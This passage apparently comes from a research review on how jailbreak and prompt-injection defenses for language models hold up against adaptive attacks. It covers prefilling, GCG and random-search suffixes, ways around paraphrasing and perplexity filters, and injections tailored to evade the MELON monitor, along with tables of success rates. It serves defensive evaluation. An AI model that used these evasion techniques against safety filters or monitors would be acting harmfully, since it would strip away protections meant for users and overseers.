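Suppose training lowers the first factor to 0.0001 but leaves the second at 0.9. The model will almost never give the harmful answer. If an attack raises the first factor to 0.5, the probability of the whole answer becomes 45%, even though the attack did nothing to the rest. These numbers are invented, but several measurements on Llama 2 fit the idea:

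- Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".
- The underlying Llama-2-7B model, before chat training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests. When the researchers prefilled "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.
- Along the text of a harmful answer, the predictions of the chat model and the underlying model differed much more in the first few tokens than later.
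- Six training steps on harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the early tokens changed most.

The researchers think ordinary training creates this pattern because people rarely write examples that begin with a harmful answer and then refuse. A model that always refuses immediately also gets no training in recovering from a harmful start.

They tested the explanation by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat such practice. They trained it on 256 harmful requests, placing the refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer in half of the cases and at the start in the other half. They also added ordinary harmless examples to preserve its usefulness. Attack success rates fell:

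| Attack | Original model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The GCG figures average the best three of ten runs, using shared suffixes with the safety system prompt in place. GCG lost less of its success than the other attacks did, which suggests that its suffixes do more than change the opening of the response. The researchers compared the new model only with the original, so some of the improvement may come from the additional refusal examples, regardless of where the refusals appeared.

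The first token may also simply reflect a decision the model reached earlier. In *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026), a simple classifier could predict refusal in three newer models from their early-to-middle layers, before they produced any output.

### What this suggests about the stronger attacks

The first-token account may explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded with a search that only raised the probability of "Sure". If refusal depends mostly on the opening tokens of the response, one affirmative token can be enough to get past it. This is an interpretation, because the prefilling test on Llama-2-7B-Chat used at least five tokens from harmful answers and so did not test a single affirmative token. The attack probably also needed its template to keep the model answering after "Sure".

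The measurements also suggest why self-transfer doubled the success rate on the 7B model. A suffix that shifts the model away from refusing one request may have much the same effect on another, so a search starting from it would need to make fewer improvements.

The closest test of this idea is in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions* (LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues, 2025), which measured how GCG suffixes changed Llama 2's activations on HarmBench requests. As the search went on, the changes became more alike across requests and pointed further away from refusal. Suffixes reused as starting points on other requests had similar effects.

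LeVi and colleagues then built an attack that prepares several suffixes and starts each new search from the one with the lowest initial loss. They report higher success rates and less computation than with standard starting points. This supports the idea that a good starting suffix already makes some of the progress the search would otherwise have to make, but the similarity itself is a correlation, and they studied gradient-based attacks rather than random search. None of these studies edited Llama-2-Chat's activations during the adaptive attack to test whether this shift makes self-transfer work.

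## Other models and defenses retested with stronger attacks

Researchers have also retested image classifiers, other language models and add-on defenses that had withstood standard attacks. Like Llama-2-Chat, most of them failed against stronger or better-tailored attacks. However, the change that made the attack succeed differed from case to case, and the method that worked on Llama-2-Chat barely works on some other models.

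### Image classifiers

This problem first appeared in research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but which a classifier mislabels. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defenses from papers at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made gradients useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. The new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's limits on image changes.

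Some of the defenses clean the image with a step g before the classifier f sees it. If g has no usable gradient, a standard attack gets stuck. But cleaning hardly changes the image, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The attack runs the cleaning step when computing the classifier's output but ignores it when computing the gradient. The gradient is therefore slightly wrong, but good enough over many small steps. Against defenses that alter the image at random, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

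The retest did not invalidate the claims made for one of the two remaining defenses, adversarial training as proposed by Madry and others. In this method, the developer keeps generating new adversarial examples against the current model and trains the model to classify them correctly. The classifier Madry and others trained this way still labelled 47% of images correctly when the attack could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. Their paper made claims only about changes of this kind, and adversarial training gives limited protection against others.

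Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient attack is failing for reasons unrelated to robustness. One is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them. This happened with Llama-2-7B-Chat, where random search with a template beat GCG. The cause was probably different, since gradient attacks with better settings do work on that model. But in both cases the gradient attack was weak, as the sign suggested.

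The pattern continued after 2018. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Tramèr and others from 2020, in which variants of known, simple attacks broke published defenses. Andriushchenko and colleagues took their definition of an adaptive attack from the 2020 study.

### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

The closest comparison to Llama-2-Chat is R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues built by applying adversarial training to a language model. They started from Mistral 7B, an open model. GCG needs about 20 minutes to find one suffix for a model of this size, so running it from scratch at every training step would take far too long. They instead kept a pool of 180 requests with suffixes and improved the suffixes gradually. Each of the 500 training steps worked as follows:

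1. Draw eight requests from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each suffix against the current model.
3. Update the model to make GCG's target text less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations.

For a prompt x, the two safety terms in the loss are

−log(1 − p(target | x)) and −log p(refusal | x).

The training reset a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the suffixes varied. It took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

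The natural baseline is Zephyr 7B, a model built from the same base without this training. On all of HarmBench's text requests, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama-2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

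R2D2 appears about six times as robust as Llama-2-Chat under GCG, but far less robust than Llama-2-Chat under TAP. On the standard requests alone, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues themselves reported that R2D2's training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested training against several different attacks.

Andriushchenko and colleagues first attacked R2D2 with the method that broke Llama-2-Chat, which combines their main template, random search and self-transfer. It succeeded on only 12% of their 50 requests, compared with 8% for the template alone. They then switched to their second template, which includes an example of unsafe behaviour and succeeded on 90% of requests without any search. Adding random search, with "Step" instead of "Sure" as the target token to suit the new template, raised this to 100%.

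On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the main template had worked better than the second in the full attack. According to the researchers, attacking R2D2 required a different prompt structure because the model had learned to refuse one in particular, a request followed by a suffix. This explanation fits R2D2's training and its weakness against TAP, which rewrites the request. However, the researchers did not test the effect of structure separately from the other differences between the templates.

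Other models needed different changes to the attack. On GPT-4o, the main template never worked, and random search added little. A template rewritten for that model reached a 72% success rate, and random search with self-transfer raised that to 100%. On Claude 3 Opus, prompts copied from an attack on GPT-4 never worked, but writing the start of the model's reply succeeded on every request.

The change that makes an attack succeed differs from model to model. If a benchmark adopted the Llama-2-Chat recipe as its standard attack, the attack would succeed on R2D2 only 12% of the time and R2D2 would look robust, even though a template with no search jailbreaks it nine times out of ten. Adaptive results are also a poor way to rank models, because researchers put different amounts of work into attacking each model. The 100% success rates on R2D2 and Llama-2-Chat show that both can be broken, but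 not which is harder to break.

### The Purple Problem

Safety training might fail because developers cannot define harm precisely. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) removed this difficulty by banning the word "purple" instead of harmful output, since a program can check for the word. They used ChatGPT to generate 3,552 questions meant to elicit the word, then trained three 7B models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, to prefer answers without it.

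All three models avoided the word on all 285 test questions. With GCG suffixes added, none avoided it on more than 3.5% of them.

The researchers next tried a simple form of adversarial training. They added ten GCG suffixes at random to half of the training questions and trained the models further. They then tested the models with ten new suffixes, optimized against the versions from before this extra training. All three models avoided the word every time, so the defense would have looked completely successful if testing had stopped there. But when the researchers ran GCG again on the newly trained models, the models avoided the word on only 0% to 8.7% of questions.

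GCG did have to work harder after each round of training. On one of the other models, an instruction-tuned version of the original Llama, it needed roughly:

| Version of the model | Suffix length | GCG steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 20 tokens | 100 |
| Trained to avoid the word | 100 tokens | 500 |
| Also trained on GCG suffixes | 300 tokens | 2,300 |

GCG with its default settings of 20 tokens and 500 steps would probably have failed on the last version and made it look robust.

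Llama-2-7B-Chat was again unusually resistant to GCG. After the adversarial training, GCG made little progress when its search used the training prompt format. When the researchers removed that format during the search, the model avoided the word on only 7.7% of questions. An attacker who has the weights can make this change, but a hosted chat service normally adds the format itself.

Kim and colleagues also tested three defenses that work on the prompt, each combined with the model trained to avoid the word. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of questions on which the model avoided the word was:

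| Defense | Plain questions | Existing suffixes | Attack adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 100% | 99.6% | 17.9% |
| Showing example refusals | 100% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 24.2% |

The adaptations were simple. Against paraphrasing, the researchers used the prompt to instruct the paraphrasing model to copy the suffix unchanged. Against the perplexity filter, they repeated a dull passage of ordinary English five times before the request, which lowered the average perplexity of the whole prompt below that of natural questions. This should not work against Boreiko and colleagues' window-by-window filter. The example refusals protected Vicuna completely against existing suffixes, but when a new search started from one of those suffixes, Vicuna avoided the word only 6.7% of the time.

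The attacker's task in this experiment is easier in one respect than a jailbreak, because GCG can optimize directly for the forbidden word, whereas a jailbreak has to lead to a whole harmful answer. The percentages therefore do not carry over to harmful requests. But the contrast between old and new suffixes does not depend on how hard the task is, and it shows that a perfect score against existing attacks can be weak evidence of robustness to new ones.

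### Twelve defenses retested in 2025

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 recent defenses. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two defenses target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a calendar entry, to make it act against its user's wishes.

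The team used four types of attack and chose the ones they thought most likely to work on each defense:

- **Gradients.** They ran GCG against one of the two jailbreak defenses.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes a prompt, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training on many such sessions improves the attacking model.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries to the target.
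- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The jailbreak defenses RPO and Circuit Breakers stopped almost no attacks on HarmBench requests. RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, let through 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of GCG attacks. Circuit Breakers, which further trains the model, let through 100%.

For most of the prompt-injection defenses, the team compared the search attack with a fixed injection template from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. They used 80 test cases and several underlying models, two of which are shown here:

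| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

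GPT-5 Mini without any defense shows the same pattern as Llama-2-Chat. The fixed template never worked on it, but the search worked three times out of four. Testing with the fixed template also could not show whether a defense helped this model, because the template's success rate was already zero without one.

Some defenses did make attacks harder. PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injections, cut the search attack's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%. It also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%, a drawback similar to Llama-2-Chat's refusals of harmless requests. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of the prompt, cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, sampling error is unlikely to explain this difference, but results also vary a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger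 budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, the fixed template succeeded against MELON 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked, and 95% with a full description. With the description, it found injections that take effect only when the agent is not summarizing. Most of the improvement over the template came from using the search, and a smaller part from giving it the description.

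People were still the strongest attackers. In the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the search, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

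The team picked the 12 defenses to cover a range of techniques rather than sampling them at random, so the results do not show what share of all defenses would fail.

### Filters that stopped the adaptive attack

There is also evidence that the attack on Llama-2-Chat is easy to block. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, ran 17 jailbreak attacks on nine models and then added eight defenses, most of them filters. Without any filter, the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues was the most successful of all. The average success rates across models were:

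| Attack | No filter | Perplexity filter | PromptGuard | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template and random search | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |

PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, blocked the strongest attack completely but hardly affected PAIR and TAP. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built on hand-written text produce similar prompts, which a classifier can learn to recognize, while PAIR and TAP write new text for each request. The researchers conclude that the field should pay less attention to attacks that start from known jailbreak text.

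This is useful to a company that runs a chat service, since many attackers copy known prompts. But as a measure of robustness, the 0% has the same weakness as the early results on Llama-2-Chat, because the attack was not adapted to its target. Its template was tuned to get past the model's refusals without the filter. An adaptive version would include the filter's verdict in the search or use a different template. Even an unskilled attacker might do better by dropping the template, because the plain questions in this test succeeded 42% of the time on the unfiltered models.

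Nasr and colleagues retested PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search that used the detector's confidence score as feedback, and the attack succeeded 94% of the time. This gives an idea of what adaptive attacks could achieve, but it does not directly refute the 0% result, because they tested prompt injections and a newer version of the classifier.

JailbreakBench offers similar evidence on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself. Chao and colleagues took the prompts that the attack had found on undefended models and sent them unchanged to the same models behind a defense:

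| Defense | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% |
| Perplexity filter | 73% | 88% |
| Erase-and-Check | 25% | 24% |
| SmoothLLM | 0% | 68% |

The perplexity filter stopped few of the prompts, probably because the long template is ordinary English, which lowers the prompt's average perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues' stricter filter stopped the attack completely until they adapted the attack to it.

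SmoothLLM makes random changes to copies of the prompt before the model answers. It blocked every prompt on Llama-2-Chat and fewer than a quarter of the successful ones on Vicuna. This is probably because Llama-2-Chat can be jailbroken only with a precisely tuned suffix, which random changes destroy, while the attack's success on Vicuna depends mostly on the template. An attacker could search for a suffix that works on average across many random changes, similar to how Athalye and colleagues attacked randomized image defenses. Chao and colleagues did not try this, and they describe results from reused prompts as only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

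Filtering the model's answers is harder to get around than filtering prompts. In the Purple Problem, a program that rejects any answer containing the word "purple" enforces the rule perfectly. A filter for real harm can only be as good as its definition of harm. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier to filter Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmless reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64.3% of the answers. Anyone running a downloaded copy of Llama-2-Chat can leave all of these filters out.

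### How researchers report robustness

Many papers on new defenses still use weak tests. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers commonly reuse a fixed set of old jailbreak prompts, or run a general attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defense.

For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues standardized the requests, the judge and the way of running defenses, but not the attacks, because they expected attackers to need different methods for different defenses. Their public leaderboard lists the type of model access each attack used and its average number of queries, with links to the prompts. They also flag any new defense or model that refuses more than 90% of the benign requests, so that nobody can top the ranking by refusing everything.

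Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, and argue that a defense does not offer real security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. They also want companies to give human testers full details of any defense in use. This is a strict standard. A company may still value a defense that only makes attacks harder, so the effort each success takes also matters. In their tests without a defense, the search typically needed 13 queries for its first success on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini.

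How attempts are counted can also change how robust a defense appears. In one of the competition's challenges, which paired MELON with GPT-5, only 1.1% of submissions succeeded, but the defense counts as a complete failure if one success is enough.

The robustness claims that survived are narrow. Madry's adversarial training held for small pixel changes of a stated size. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defenses that includes CaMeL because their attack was bound to fail on most of the test cases. In these systems, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction cannot add a step. This protection does not rely on the model recognizing an attack, but it only works for tasks that the agent can plan in advance.
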